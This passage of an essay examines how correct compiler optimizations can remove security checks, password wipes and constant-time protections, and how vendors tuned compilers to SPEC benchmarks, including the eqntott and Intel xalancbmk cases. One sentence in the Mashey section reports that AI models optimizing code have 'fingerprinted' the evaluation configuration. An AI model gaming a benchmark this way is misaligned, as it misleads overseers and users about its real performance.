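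Experienced programmers made these mistakes too. Dividing the most negative 64-bit integer by −1 overflows, and Wang and colleagues showed the Postgres developers that a single query containing this division could crash the server. Wang and colleagues sent a patch that compared the number directly with the most negative value. The Postgres developers preferred their own test, which negated the number and checked whether its sign had changed. Negating the most negative integer also overflows, so a compiler may delete that test too. Wang and colleagues called the test a time bomb, although no compiler that they examined deleted it at the time.

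The problem has persisted since the 2013 survey. Ruohonen and Sierszecki (2026), in *Undefined Behavior in C and C++*, rebuilt nearly a whole Linux desktop with GCC's tool for detecting undefined behaviour, then carried out 59 ordinary tasks, such as adding 2 and 2 in the calculator. They collected nearly 11,000 distinct warnings from 32 programs and libraries. Logging in alone produced more than 500, before the user had opened anything. Some of these warnings may be false alarms or harmless, since such tools are known to produce both. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the premise that programmers keep undefined operations out of their programs.

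Compiler writers reply that a rule still holds even if programmers often break it, and that programmers should fix their broken code. They can also point out that exploiting undefined behaviour is an old and widespread practice among compilers. Wang and colleagues tested twelve compilers on six common safety checks, and every compiler deleted at least one. A GCC release from 2001 already removed a signed overflow test.

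But the same comparison supports the programmers' complaint. The 2001 version of GCC deleted one of the six checks, and the 2013 version deleted five. A check could work for ten years, pass every test, and then disappear when somebody upgraded the compiler. Turning optimization off didn't reliably prevent this, because a few of the compilers deleted checks even at their lowest optimization setting.

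As Popescu and Lopes point out, today's processors handle overflow the same way, so the original reason for leaving it undefined, portability, has largely gone, and it now stays undefined mainly because of the optimizations that have since come to rely on it.

### Valid reasoning from a false premise

GCC's 1999 announcement that it would delete some null checks gave a reason that hardly depends on the standard. If a program has already read through a pointer, the pointer can't be null, because the read would have faulted. The announcement added that programs relying on reads through null pointers not to fault were relying on undefined behaviour, and it named a flag, `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks`, that would turn the optimization off for them.

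In the tun attack the read did not fault. The optimizer's inference was valid, but one of its premises was false, and so was its conclusion. Calling the method deduction, as compiler writers do, is misleading because a deduction is only as certain as its premises, and here nobody had checked them. Yodaiken objects more sharply that the compiler assumes overflow can't happen "even while generating code that produces the condition". In the account example, the finished program contains an addition that will wrap, but no longer contains the test for wrapping.

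The argument became heated after the attack. On a Linux mailing list, one programmer called the deletion a compiler bug, whatever the "language lawyer" developers might say. Eager (2009), a compiler developer, replied in *Linux "NULL pointer dereferece" in the News* that compilers infer from the code which changes to make. The optimizer could not distinguish the deleted check in tun from thousands of redundant ones. Lattner makes the same point more generally: a compiler can't always determine whether code that seems unreachable is dead or a sign of a bug, because that would require solving the halting problem.

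A compiler that can't tell the difference could at least report what it deletes. Sabin (2009), writing to a security mailing list in the week after Zdrnja's article, asked why GCC had no warning for null checks it treated as useless. One reason, according to Lattner, is that these optimizations apply constantly in correct programs, so almost all warnings would be noise. Another is that by the time one applies, the compiler has transformed the code so often that it can no longer describe the problem. Lattner imagines a message that begins by explaining that the problem appeared after three levels of inlining and a proof about thirteen pointers.

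Stack weakens this defence. Wang and colleagues judged only four of its 68 reports on Postgres to be about harmless redundant code, and the developers of the Kerberos login system confirmed all 11 reports on their code. Precise warnings were possible but slow to produce. Stack took 62 minutes to analyse a Linux kernel that took 33 minutes to build. It also missed three of ten known examples. Lattner's objection holds for a warning inside an ordinary compiler, but is much weaker for a separate check before a release.

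The assumption does no harm in some settings. Regehr's *Undefined Behavior != Unsafe Programming* describes the compiler for Swift, a language in which a program must stop if an addition overflows. If a Swift function adds two numbers that it has just cut down to 16 bits, their 64-bit sum can't overflow, so the compiler leaves out the overflow check and passes the addition to LLVM marked as one that never overflows. About one in eight additions in Swift's benchmark suite is marked this way. LLVM relies on the same kind of assumption as in the C examples, but here another part of the system has established that it is true. Regehr calls undefined behaviour a dangerous trade-off only where programmers must guarantee for themselves that it won't occur.

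### How much speed it buys

*What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (Lattner, LLVM Project, 2011) gives the usual examples of how undefined behaviour makes code faster. One is a loop that sets 10,000 numbers to zero. Because C forbids a program to treat the same memory as two unrelated types, Clang can replace the loop with a single call that clears the whole block. Without the rule, the loop runs several times slower. Regehr had heard of 50% gains from undefined overflow in some signal-processing code, but he doubted that, for most programs, anyone could measure what compilers gained from assuming that loops end.

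The most cited case concerns a loop that looks harmless:

```c
for (int i = 0; i <= n; ++i)
    a[i] = 42;
```

On a 64-bit processor an address has 64 bits, but `i` has only 32. A plain translation has to convert `i` to 64 bits on every pass before it can find `a[i]`. Keeping a 64-bit counter from the start would be quicker. The two versions differ only if `i` passes 2,147,483,647, where a 32-bit counter would wrap to a negative number and a 64-bit one would keep rising. Since that overflow is undefined, the compiler may use the wider counter. Popescu and Lopes put the gain at up to 40% on some processors.

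Nuno Lopes at first defended such gains. In a mailing-list reply to Lucian Popescu before their joint study, he cited a 39% speed-up in one loop, said the benefits were not negligible, and suggested measuring each kind of undefined behaviour separately, which they then did.

They identified 18 ways in which LLVM exploits undefined behaviour and gave each one a flag to switch it off. Six of the flags already existed, and they wrote the other twelve. They compiled 24 programs totalling 7.3 million lines of code, including video encoders, compression tools, a database and LLVM itself, and ran 129 performance tests on servers with Intel, AMD and ARM processors. They built each program in two ways, once file by file and once with *link-time optimization*, in which the compiler works on the whole program together. They treated changes of 2% or less as noise.

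The gains across whole programs were minimal. The average effect was small on Intel and AMD processors because they execute many instructions at once and can often fit in a few extra ones without slowing down. The ARM server was more sensitive. When the researchers switched off an assumption, programs on it ran slower on average without link-time optimization but faster on average with it, in some cases by more than 10%. Switching off all 18 assumptions together gave the worst results on every machine.

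Popescu and Lopes then traced twelve individual changes to their causes. The largest loss was 13%, in a program that reads JSON data, and link-time optimization recovered it. They judged that moderate improvements to LLVM would recover five smaller losses. One of the five, a 3.2% slowdown in a compression tool, came from the flag that keeps null checks. None of the twelve came from making overflow wrap or from keeping endless loops.

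Some of the changes had little to do with the assumptions. An image program became 7% faster when the compiler had to add checks to its divisions, because the extra code pushed a busy loop to a better position in memory. Under another flag, the same program slowed by 2.2% when a function that the benchmark never called grew by 16 bytes and pushed a loop to a worse position. A change of a few per cent may therefore come from where code sits in memory rather than from a clever optimization.

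Only two losses seemed impossible to recover with standard compiler techniques: 3% in the database SQLite and 4% in the JSON program. The JSON program's developers had written 30 explicit statements telling the compiler that certain conditions always hold. When the compiler could no longer assume these were true, it could prove 13 of them but had to test the other 17 at run time. A promise that programmers deliberately wrote down is a much better basis for an optimization than one that follows from a clause they may never have read.

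The study covers only one compiler and the kinds of undefined behaviour that Popescu and Lopes found, and they think they probably missed some. It measures how much compilers gain by exploiting undefined behaviour, not how much slower C programs would run if the language were made safe. With all 18 flags on, a program can still write past the end of an array. In other work that Popescu and Lopes cite, compilers added protective checks, and some programs ran almost three times slower.

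So particular loops do depend on these assumptions for their speed, but on this evidence whole programs mostly do not. Even in the 40% loop, a programmer can get the fast version without any assumption about overflow by declaring the counter as a 64-bit number.

### Changing the contract

Neither side persuaded the other, and much of the practical progress has come from changing the rules. The quickest way to do that is with a compiler flag such as `-fwrapv`, which makes signed overflow wrap in GCC and Clang, so the account check at the start works as its author intended. Lattner warns that people who use such flags are writing a "non-portable dialect" similar to C, and another compiler may lack the flag or interpret it differently.

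Linux took this route. A commit dated 15 July 2009 added `-fno-delete-null-pointer-checks` to the kernel's build settings, and the public record of the tun vulnerability (*CVE-2009-1897*) lists its absence as one of the conditions for the attack. The flag was still there in January 2021, when Wunner (2021) questioned it in a message to other kernel developers. Wunner was working on packet-sending code, where a pointless null check caused a measurable slowdown. Another developer recalled the tun attack, and Wunner settled for keeping the flag and marking individual functions in busy code as never receiving a null pointer. As in the JSON program, a programmer now makes the promise explicitly, in the code where it improves performance.

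*Sanitizers* help programmers keep their promise to avoid undefined operations. A sanitizer is a compiler option that adds checks to a test version of a program and reports undefined operations as they happen. Ruohonen and Sierszecki used one for their desktop experiment. Sanitizers find only the undefined operations that a particular run triggers, and most slow a program down too much for everyday use.

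Language committees have also narrowed some of the gaps. In an example from Popescu and Lopes, a function sets a variable to 1 if a condition is true, then returns the variable. If the condition is false, the function reads the variable before it has been set. Because that read was undefined, a compiler could return 1 every time. The C++26 draft reclassifies most such reads as *erroneous behaviour*. The program is still wrong, and a compiler may warn about it or stop it, but otherwise the variable holds a fixed value that the compiler has chosen. The compiler can no longer assume the read never happens. Programmers who need the old behaviour for speed can request it for individual variables.

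Signed overflow and reads through null pointers are still undefined in both C and the C++26 draft, so the flags remain the only general remedy for them.

Both languages have changed their rules for endless loops. Since 2011, C has exempted loops whose condition is a constant, such as `while (1)`. The C++26 draft exempts only *trivial* infinite loops, which have a constant condition and an empty body, like the one that halts the kernel after a fatal error. epa (2024), in *Infinite loop language lawyering*, a reader's comment on the C++ change, argues that undefined behaviour was always excessive, since a rule that let compilers assume a loop ends would have allowed the same optimization. Regehr's Fermat search has a constant condition and a body full of arithmetic, so a C compiler now has to let it run forever, but a C++ compiler may still assume that it ends.

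## Deleted code that had a purpose the standard does not recognise

In the cases where a compiler deleted an overflow check or a null check, the programmer's code had performed an undefined operation. But a compiler without bugs can also delete code that matters from a program that obeys every rule of C.

### A password left in memory

A program that has checked a password should wipe it from memory. The usual code, adapted from Yang, Johannesmeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Dead Store Elimination (Still) Considered Harmful*, is:

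```c
char *password = malloc(SIZE);
/* read and check the password */
memset(password, 0, SIZE);
free(password);
```

`memset` fills the buffer with zeros, and `free` gives the memory back. A C program may not read a buffer after freeing it, so nothing the program does later can depend on the zeros. Compiler writers call such a write a *dead store*. GCC and Clang both remove dead stores once optimization is on, which is called *dead-store elimination*. The as-if rule allows this because the program's output is the same with or without the zeros.

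Deleting the wipe matters only to someone outside the program. `free` doesn't erase anything, so the password stays in memory until something else overwrites it. In *From RISKS*, a message to the developers of the remote-login software OpenSSH, Miller (2002) says that anyone who can look at the machine's raw memory can read the password, and that the operating system may copy that memory to disk. Some attackers don't need access to the machine. Yang and colleagues cite an OpenSSH flaw, patched in January 2016, that combined a memory-disclosure bug with failed wipes and let a malicious server read a user's private keys. A deleted wipe does no harm until somebody finds a way to read the memory, which is the situation the programmer wrote the wipe for.

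In 2002, GCC's developers received a bug report about the optimizer removing a call to `memset` that was said to be necessary for security. A developer with the user name fw (2002) closed the report, writing that the call had no externally visible effect under the C specification. Wagner (2002), in *Optimizer Removes Code Necessary for Security*, objected within the hour, quoting GCC's own statement that a compiler has a bug if its output "does not correctly execute the input source code". Weimer (2002) replied that "correctly" meant according to the C standard and GCC's documentation, "not just 'as expected'". The argument has changed little since, and *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes compiler developers who expect users to know every assumption in the language specification, and users who wrongly assume that their code is secure.

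Yang and colleagues measured how often Clang removes memory wipes in practice. They chose eleven well-known security projects that all had some technique for wiping memory. They modified Clang to report each write it removed because the program never used that memory again, then built every project with its default optimization settings. Checking the reports by hand, they found that Clang had removed 51 wipes, 32 of them on sensitive data such as keys.

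Only Bitcoin, OpenSSH and OpenSSL had a sound wiping function and used it consistently. Four projects had a function that could fail in at least one configuration. Another four had a sound function but sometimes called plain `memset` instead. Some of these findings concern risks rather than actual losses. Libsodium's function could fail in some configurations, but its default build lost no wipes, and the four wipes that the anonymity software Tor lost did not involve sensitive data.

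Ordinary tests can't detect a missing wipe. Yang and colleagues thought the only reliable check was to inspect the compiled program by hand, and they warned that a wipe that remains under one combination of compiler, platform and settings may be missing under another.

### When running time reveals the secret

Suppose an electronic lock checks a six-digit code one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. An attacker who can time the lock precisely tries different first digits until one takes slightly longer, then does the same for the second digit, and so on. This takes at most 60 attempts, whereas guessing whole codes could take a million.

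Cryptographers therefore write *constant-time* code, in which secrets don't influence which instructions run or which memory addresses the program uses. Even choosing between two numbers takes some care. The obvious `bit ? x : y` may compile to a jump that the processor takes for one value of the secret bit and not for the other. A constant-time version uses arithmetic:

```c
uint32_t mask = -(uint32_t)bit;
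return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

If `bit` is 1, the mask is all ones, so the first half gives `x` and the second gives zero. If `bit` is 0, the mask is zero and the result is `y`. The processor performs the same operations in both cases.

A compiler that recognises this branch-free pattern may turn it back into a conditional jump. The change is a correct refinement because the new code returns the same number for every input and C doesn't count running time as observable, but the jump reopens the timing leak.

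Simon, Chisnall and Anderson (2018), in *What you get is what you C*, compiled four constant-time versions of this choice for 32-bit Intel processors. They used three releases of Clang at four optimization levels and compiled each function both as part of its caller and in a separate library, which gave 32 combinations per release. When the secret bit was a Boolean value, Clang 3.0 inserted a jump in 7 of the 32, and releases 3.3 and 3.9 each did so in 14. Only one of the four versions stayed constant-time in every combination. It used the same arithmetic as one of the versions that failed but split it across several small functions, and nothing in the C language would lead a programmer to expect that to matter.

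In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) looked for the same failure in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. They built the libraries with more than twenty releases of GCC and LLVM, at up to seven optimization levels, for six types of processor. They then ran each cryptographic routine eight times in an emulator and compared the instructions and memory addresses. Only the secret key changed between runs, so any difference had to come from the key.

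About 85% of the 44,604 planned experiments ran to completion. Of the 5,716 programs that compiled, 7.5% had at least one secret-dependent branch and 6.4% at least one secret-dependent memory access. Five of the eight libraries were affected, including HACL\*, whose source code researchers had formally verified to be free of such leaks. When compiling one HACL\* function for two types of processor, LLVM replaced the mask arithmetic with branches.

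These percentages describe the combinations that Schneider and colleagues tried, not the programs people use. Leaks were rarer on the most common processors, and many library developers promise constant-time behaviour only for certain compilers and machines. They also didn't establish whether an attacker could exploit each leak, but they may have missed leaks that eight runs didn't trigger. Newer compilers tended to introduce more leaks, with a marked rise from LLVM 12, which began simplifying mask arithmetic more aggressively. Turning optimization off reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them.

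Some of the changes probably didn't make the program any faster. When LLVM 15 compiles the Botan library for a RISC-V processor, it adds a test for whether a value is zero so that the program can skip a single exclusive-or, one of the fastest instructions. Schneider and colleagues expect the skip to be slower than the instruction, and the change removes a protection from Botan's users.

### The correctness-security gap

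D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015) named this kind of failure in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*. A *correctness-security gap* arises when an optimization preserves what a program computes but violates a security guarantee in the source code. They stress that the optimization can be formally sound and correctly implemented. They don't call a compiler buggy for failing to meet a goal its designers never set.

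They sort the cases into three classes: secrets that persist in memory, security checks that disappear because of undefined behaviour, and leaks through side channels such as running time. One of their examples of the first class involves no deletion at all:

```c
int secret = 0;
if (privileged)
    secret = 0xFBADC0DE;
```

If the compiler predicts that most runs will be privileged, it may store the secret first and reset the variable to 0 when `privileged` is false. The variable ends up with the same value as in the original code, but the secret now enters memory briefly even in an unprivileged run, which the programmer had taken care to prevent.

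D'Silva and colleagues explain why a correctness proof misses this by describing the proof as a game. A security analyst picks a run of the optimized program, and the compiler writer must find a run of the original that looks the same. If only the values passed into and out of functions are visible, the compiler writer can always match a run in which the optimizer has removed a dead store. If the contents of abandoned memory are visible too, the analyst wins by picking a run that leaves the password there. The two versions of the game differ only in what is visible, which is Beh in the notation of refinement.

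Adding running time to Beh would rule out almost every optimization, so constant-time code needs a weaker requirement. Write *T*(*Q*, *x*, *k*) for the sequence of instructions and memory addresses that program *Q* uses on public input *x* with secret *k*. The requirement is that, for any two secrets *k*₁ and *k*₂,

*T*(*Q*, *x*, *k*₁) = *T*(*Q*, *x*, *k*₂).

The constant-time requirement compares two runs of the same program, whereas refinement compares the new program with the old one. A compiler can therefore make the code much faster and still meet the requirement, as long as it does so equally for every secret. Researchers have proved that a version of CompCert preserves constant-time behaviour, but Schneider and colleagues note that few people use such compilers because they support fewer processors and produce slower code.

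After a compiler removes dead stores, checking for new leaks can be much harder than checking correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that the correctness of the removal can be verified in polynomial time. Deciding whether it introduced a new leak is PSPACE-hard even for programs with finitely many states, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. For programs in general, the problem is undecidable. Deng and Namjoshi therefore propose an approximate optimizer that is guaranteed not to add leaks.

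### Getting the compiler to keep the code

A programmer who wants to keep a wipe has to give the compiler a reason that its rules recognise. One way is to write the zeros through a pointer to volatile data:

```c
volatile char *p = password;
while (size--)
    *p++ = 0;
```

Compilers must perform accesses to volatile objects, and Yang and colleagues found that erasing a buffer through a volatile pointer worked with GCC, Clang and Microsoft's compiler. But the buffer itself isn't volatile, and the C11 standard lets each compiler define whether such a write counts as a volatile access. Simon and colleagues cite a discussion in which LLVM's developers concluded that a compiler may remove even a volatile write if the variable is local and nothing can read the result.

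OpenSSL 1.0.2 called `memset` through a volatile function pointer so that the compiler couldn't know which function was being called. Yang and colleagues point out that the standard would still allow a compiler to read the pointer, check whether it points to `memset`, and skip the call if it does. They knew of no compiler that did this.

A *compiler barrier* is an empty piece of assembly code. The programmer declares that it may read or change memory, and the compiler doesn't look inside, so it has to assume that the barrier could read the zeros. Barriers are easy to get wrong. The login system Kerberos used one that didn't mention the buffer's address, so Clang could still remove the wipe before it. Linux passes the address to the barrier, which works in practice, but only with compilers that accept this syntax.

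Other programmers put the wiping function in a separate file, so that the compiler doesn't have its code when compiling the caller. Link-time optimization defeats this by optimizing across files. Simon and colleagues call this contest with compiler writers a pointless arms race.

C23, the 2023 edition of the standard, lets programmers state this purpose through the function `memset_explicit`. Ojeda (2020) proposed it in *secure_clear (update to N2599)*, with the stated purpose of making sensitive information inaccessible. Felker (2023), in *C23*, a message to other library developers, quotes the accompanying footnote, which states the intention that the write "is always performed (i.e., never elided), regardless of optimizations".

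The new wording also has slack. Desaulniers (2024), reviewing a patch to add the function to LLVM's C library, wanted `memset` and a compiler barrier first, because the standard didn't require the patch's extra hardening. Ballman (2024), who represents LLVM on the C committee, accepted that as a first step but didn't think LLVM should wait for the standard to change before doing more. Switching off the machine would make the information inaccessible, and in *Implement `memset_explicit`*, a related discussion, one participant jokingly asked whether a version that did so after waiting ten seconds would conform.

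Even if the compiler keeps the code that wipes a key, parts of the key may remain, because the compiled program may have copied them into registers or temporary memory that no variable in the source code refers to. *Erasing Sensitive Data*, a section of the GNU C Library manual, says the only more thorough method at present is to write the whole sensitive operation in assembly language.

Simon and colleagues showed that a compiler could do better if programmers could specify what they wanted. They added an annotation to Clang that makes a function erase the registers and temporary memory it has used before it returns. Their first design also erased after every function called along the way, making programs 1.86 to 3.39 times slower. Erasing only once, at the end, slowed them by about 1 to 2%. They also added a built-in operation for choosing between two values in constant time, which slowed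 one key exchange by less than 1% and made an RSA routine about 4% faster than it was with OpenSSL's handwritten technique.

Yang and colleagues tried to infer the purpose instead. Their version of Clang keeps a dead store if it writes a constant to a fixed number of bytes in a variable that is about to go out of use, since that is what a wipe usually looks like. Wagner had suggested much the same in 2002, when he asked whether the optimizer could leave in any `memset` that writes zeros. The rule also preserves some useless writes, but the effect on speed is small enough to accept, since the modified compiler's speed stayed within 1% of normal on SPEC's 2006 programs.

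### Unobservable and unwanted

Whether an effect is observable depends on the specification, and whether it is unwanted depends on people. Dead-code elimination works well because the two usually go together, but all four combinations occur:

| Effect | Must a C compiler keep it? | Does the owner want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating an average that nothing uses | No | No |
| Wiping a password before freeing its memory | No | Yes |
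| Printing a debugging message left in by mistake | Yes | No |
| Writing a security log to a file | Yes | Yes |

Even people who can see the code before and after optimization disagree about some cases. For *CISB-Bench*, Pradhan, Saini and colleagues (2026) collected 429 small C programs from reports about GCC and LLVM and asked which showed a *compiler-introduced security bug*. A program qualified if the compiler caused or materially enabled the failure, the compiler's action changed the program's behaviour or a protection the user had requested, and the change affected security. This definition covers both ordinary compiler mistakes and correct optimizations.

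Two undergraduates who had taken compiler courses judged every program independently and agreed on 86.0% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.662, where 1 is perfect agreement. A doctoral researcher settled the 60 cases on which they disagreed. The final collection has 280 security bugs and 149 programs that don't qualify. Only 8 of the bugs are mainly about the handling of sensitive data, and 86 of the programs that don't qualify involve equivalent or harmless behaviour. Pradhan and colleagues chose the programs to make a difficult test, so these counts don't show how common each problem is.

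Removing an operation that is dead or unobservable isn't necessarily a security bug. By C's definition, though, the code that wipes the password from memory is both, so a reviewer has to learn its purpose from a comment, a bug report or the programmer.

Whether deleting code counts as legitimate optimization can change while the program stays the same. For example, a programmer may store an intermediate result in a variable only to inspect it in a debugger. An optimizing compiler can delete the variable, which is a nuisance during debugging but welcome once the program is finished.

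Safety checks can look redundant when they aren't. Many null checks are pointless, but Simon and colleagues describe cryptographers who read the same variable several times in case an attacker has altered the memory with a laser. In C's abstract machine, an ordinary variable keeps its value until the program changes it, so the compiler may remove the repeated reads, even though they are redundant only if the hardware behaves as the standard assumes.

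The standard's list covers some logging but not all of it. If a program writes each failed login to a file, a C compiler must preserve the entries, even though no later result depends on them. But an optimizer with access to the whole program may remove the writes as dead stores if the program keeps the entries only in memory, for an engineer to examine after a crash.

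## Optimizations aimed at a benchmark: the SPEC rules

An optimization can be unfair in a benchmark even if it preserves the program's observable behaviour and every protection the program's owner wanted. The most detailed rules about this come from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that workstation makers founded in 1988. Its members now include hardware and software companies, universities and researchers. In May 2026, after several years of joint work by competing organizations, SPEC released SPEC CPU 2026, the current version of its processor benchmarks (SPEC, 2026).

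### What a published score claims

Most of the 52 benchmarks come from real programs, including the Python interpreter, a chess engine and an ocean model. SPEC distributes them as source code, and the tester, often a computer maker, supplies the machine and the compiler. According to the overview SPEC publishes with the suites, its tools calculate scores in the speed suites by dividing a fixed reference time by the time the tested machine took. An Othello program took 37,556 seconds on the reference machine, so a machine that finishes it in 2,956 seconds scores about 12.7.

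A suite's score is the geometric mean of its programs' individual scores, which for ten programs is the tenth root of their product. A compiler that doubles the speed of one program and does nothing for the other nine therefore raises the suite's score by about 7%. That is a worthwhile gain for work that may affect only a few lines of code.

SPEC blocked the crudest ways of saving time long ago. Its overview warns against timing loops that a compiler can delete as dead code, so its benchmarks print results, which SPEC's tools compare with the expected output, usually within a tolerance. This check also limits how vendors can exploit undefined behaviour. Some of the benchmarks break the language standard, as real programs do, and SPEC lets a compiler assume that they follow it only if they still produce the right answers. Compiling such a program to nothing, as Regehr jokingly suggested, would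 fail the output check.

The output check covers only the inputs that SPEC supplies, and it can't show whether an optimization is useful anywhere else. Under SPEC's rules for the 2026 suites, a published score makes three claims:

- The tester observed this performance.
- Other people can obtain the same performance with components that they can actually buy.
- The methods behind it are of production quality and generally applicable.

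When an optimization works on one benchmark and nothing else, the first two claims are still true. The program did run that fast, and anyone with the same machine and compiler can repeat the result. Only the third claim is false, but buyers depend on it because they want to know how fast the machine will run other programs. They need *transfer*, which means that a measured gain persists on independent programs or on *held-out inputs*, those kept from the optimizer and used only for the final check.

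### Mashey's ladder

John Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, worked for the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in the 1990s. In a newsgroup discussion about building a copy of SPEC's suite, Mashey (1995), in *gcc as benchmark?*, warned that benchmarks degrade over time as compiler writers make "frenzied efforts to crack them". In January 1996 Mashey followed this with a ladder of seven kinds of tuning, running from sensible to dishonest:

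1. Compile the benchmark with a simple optimization setting, as many people do with their own code.
2. Find out where the program spends its time, try many compiler options, and rework the code if the rules allow it. Some customers put this much effort into their own programs.
3. Use the benchmark to discover where the compiler generates poor code, and fix the compiler.
4. Add a new compiler option because of the benchmark. The option may help other programs, but in the worst case it makes sense only for this one.
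5. Add an optimization aimed precisely at the benchmark that achieves little elsewhere.
6. Make the compiler recognise the benchmark itself, for instance by its file name.
7. Add a targeted optimization that generates wrong code, which the benchmark happens not to expose.

Mashey had no objection to using benchmarks to fix a compiler and thought it good when the fixes were generally useful. Problems arise when an optimization is targeted precisely at a benchmark. One compiler for Intel's i860 processor produced scores 30 to 40% higher than expected on Dhrystone, a small artificial benchmark that spends much of its time copying a 30-character string. The compiler padded the string to 32 bytes, aligned it in memory, and replaced the copy with two 16-byte loads and two 16-byte stores. This worked only because the string was a constant available at compile time. Most programs copy strings through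 pointers, so the compiler can't determine their length or position. Mashey noted that the optimization broke nothing, but that the resulting scores were irrelevant to almost everything else.

A Fortran compiler went further and searched its input for the word "DONGARRA". Jack Dongarra was an author of the LINPACK benchmark, so the compiler treated any program containing his name as LINPACK and could emit perfect code prepared for it. Making a program's behaviour depend on recognizing the configuration under evaluation is called *fingerprinting*, and AI models that optimize code have done it too.

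In Mashey's example of wrong code, another compiler aimed at Dhrystone assumed that strings would always be well aligned. When somebody moved the string to a legal but misaligned position, the compiler generated the same instructions and the program crashed.

Of the seven steps, only the last violates refinement. The compiler that looked for Dongarra's name could have translated every program correctly, LINPACK included.

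### Large gains that nobody aimed for

A sudden jump in one benchmark score doesn't prove that anyone targeted that benchmark. Mashey distinguished the padded string copy from an earlier episode in which Dhrystone 1.1 became much faster because compilers had begun to analyse whole functions and remove dead code, which Dhrystone happened to contain a lot of.

Something similar happened to matrix300, a benchmark in SPEC's 1989 suite that multiplied large matrices. A matrix of 300 by 300 eight-byte numbers takes 720,000 bytes. If the processor's cache is smaller than that, a plain multiplication keeps fetching the same numbers from slower memory. *Cache blocking* divides the matrices into small tiles, say 30 by 30 numbers or 7,200 bytes each, and does as much work as possible with a few tiles before moving on. A preprocessor from Kuck & Associates made this change automatically, and matrix300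 stopped being a useful benchmark. The technique also helps other programs that work on large matrices, so Mashey counted it as real progress.

In both cases the benchmark lost its value without anyone cheating. Mashey conjectured that SPEC had encouraged better compilers by giving compiler makers real programs to compete on.

### The eqntott dispute

The case that prompted the ladder, an optimization of eqntott, was harder to place. Eqntott, a program in SPEC's 1992 suite, turns Boolean equations into truth tables and spends much of its time comparing lists of 16-bit numbers. Several compilers began generating code that loads two or four of these numbers at once. If two lists agree in their first 1,000 numbers, comparing four at a time takes 250 comparisons instead of 1,000. The code needs to check the individual numbers in a group only when the groups differ.

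A participant in the newsgroup thread *EQNTOTT Vectors of 16 bit Numbers* predicted that every vendor's integer score would soon rise by 23%, and asked whether anyone expected Microsoft Word to speed up by a "magic" 23%. Mashey put the eqntott optimization on the fifth step because it targeted a few lines of code to raise a whole suite's score.

Cliff Click, a compiler developer, disagreed. He pointed out that the optimization is a special case of *vectorization*, in which a processor handles several small values in one operation. If a program applies a filter to a large image with one byte per pixel, loading several pixels at once is the right thing to do. SPEC's own notes on eqntott called the wider loads legitimate if properly implemented, but added that only programs with similar data benefit.

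Mashey replied that they didn't really disagree. A general vectorizer that sped up eqntott and plenty of other code would be fine, as cache blocking had been. But everything Mashey had seen suggested that vendors were using precise recognizers for eqntott instead. Click conceded in the same exchange that compilers generally applied the trick only to code that very closely matched eqntott's, because the general version was hard to build safely.

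The idea was general, and someone judging only the idea would side with Click. But the implementations were so narrow that they would probably have made no difference to an image filter.

Intel's version was also wrong. Click explained that a faulty vectorization could exit eqntott's loop too early and still give the right answer on SPEC's input, so it passed the output check. According to an Intel statement preserved by CPU Shack, a test version of its compiler had raised Intel's integer scores by 15 to 18%, and the company promised corrected results within ten days. Mashey credited people at Motorola and IBM with finding the fault. Competitors have a strong incentive to inspect each other's compiled code, and Mashey thought that doing so was sometimes the only way to learn what a compiler had done.

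### The rules from 1995 to 2017

The rules for SPEC's 1995 suites (SPEC 1994, revised September 1995) contain two requirements that cover the top of Mashey's ladder. An optimization must generate correct code for a class of programs larger than a SPEC benchmark or suite, which excludes code that works only on the benchmark. It must also improve the performance of such a class, which excludes optimizations that are correct everywhere but useful only on the benchmark. The vendor must also make the compiler available, document and support it, and encourage its general use.

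SPEC admitted in the same document that it is "sometimes hard to draw an exact line" between fair optimizations that happen to help its benchmarks and optimizations that "specifically target" them. If SPEC thought a vendor had crossed the line, it could ask the vendor to withdraw the optimization or make it more general. Its example of an offence was pattern matching on benchmark code, which is how Click had described the eqntott trick.

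SPEC (2006) kept both the admission and the example in the rules for the 2000 suites. SPEC (2020) changed "specifically target" to "exclusively target" in the rules for the 2017 suites, and required the tester to be able to make a "credible public claim" that a class of real applications may benefit. The rules still did not define how large the class had to be or how much its programs had to gain.

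### The Intel ruling of 2024

In early 2024 SPEC attached a note to many results from its 2017 suites, including an xFusion server result first published the previous April (SPEC, 2023). SPEC wrote that Intel's compiler had improved performance on the xalancbmk benchmark by using "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to perform a transformation of "narrow applicability". SPEC would no longer publish results that used this transformation, but it left the old ones in its database for historical reference.

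The benchmark is based on Xalan, a real program that converts XML documents into other formats such as web pages. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reported more than 2,600 marked results, mostly from machines with Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors, and gave the affected compiler versions as 2022.0 to 2023.0. Many of the results belonged to companies that had simply used Intel's compiler. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) found no such note on the results it checked from version 2023.2.3.

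TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* repeats estimates by the hardware site Phoronix that the transformation could raise the overall integer score by 9% in the speed suite and about 4% in the throughput suite. Each suite has ten benchmarks, so if the whole gain came from xalancbmk, that program must have run about 2.4 times as fast in the speed suite (1.09 to the tenth power) and about 1.5 times as fast in the throughput suite.

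ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a marked result with one from a newer Intel processor and compiler. The newer processor had nearly the same core design but ran at higher clock speeds, and it won nine of the ten integer tests, losing only on xalancbmk. The two servers differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment, but one would expect a loss on that test alone if Intel had removed the transformation.

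Intel told TechRadar, "We respect the SPEC committee decision", and added that it was focused on the performance of customers' real workloads. Intel didn't describe or defend the transformation in its statement.

Some readers of these reports defended Intel's optimization. A ServeTheHome commenter noted that Xalan is a real application and that other translation programs might contain similar code. A Tom's Hardware commenter argued that either the benchmark represents some real use, in which case Intel had optimized for that use, or it represents none and is worthless.

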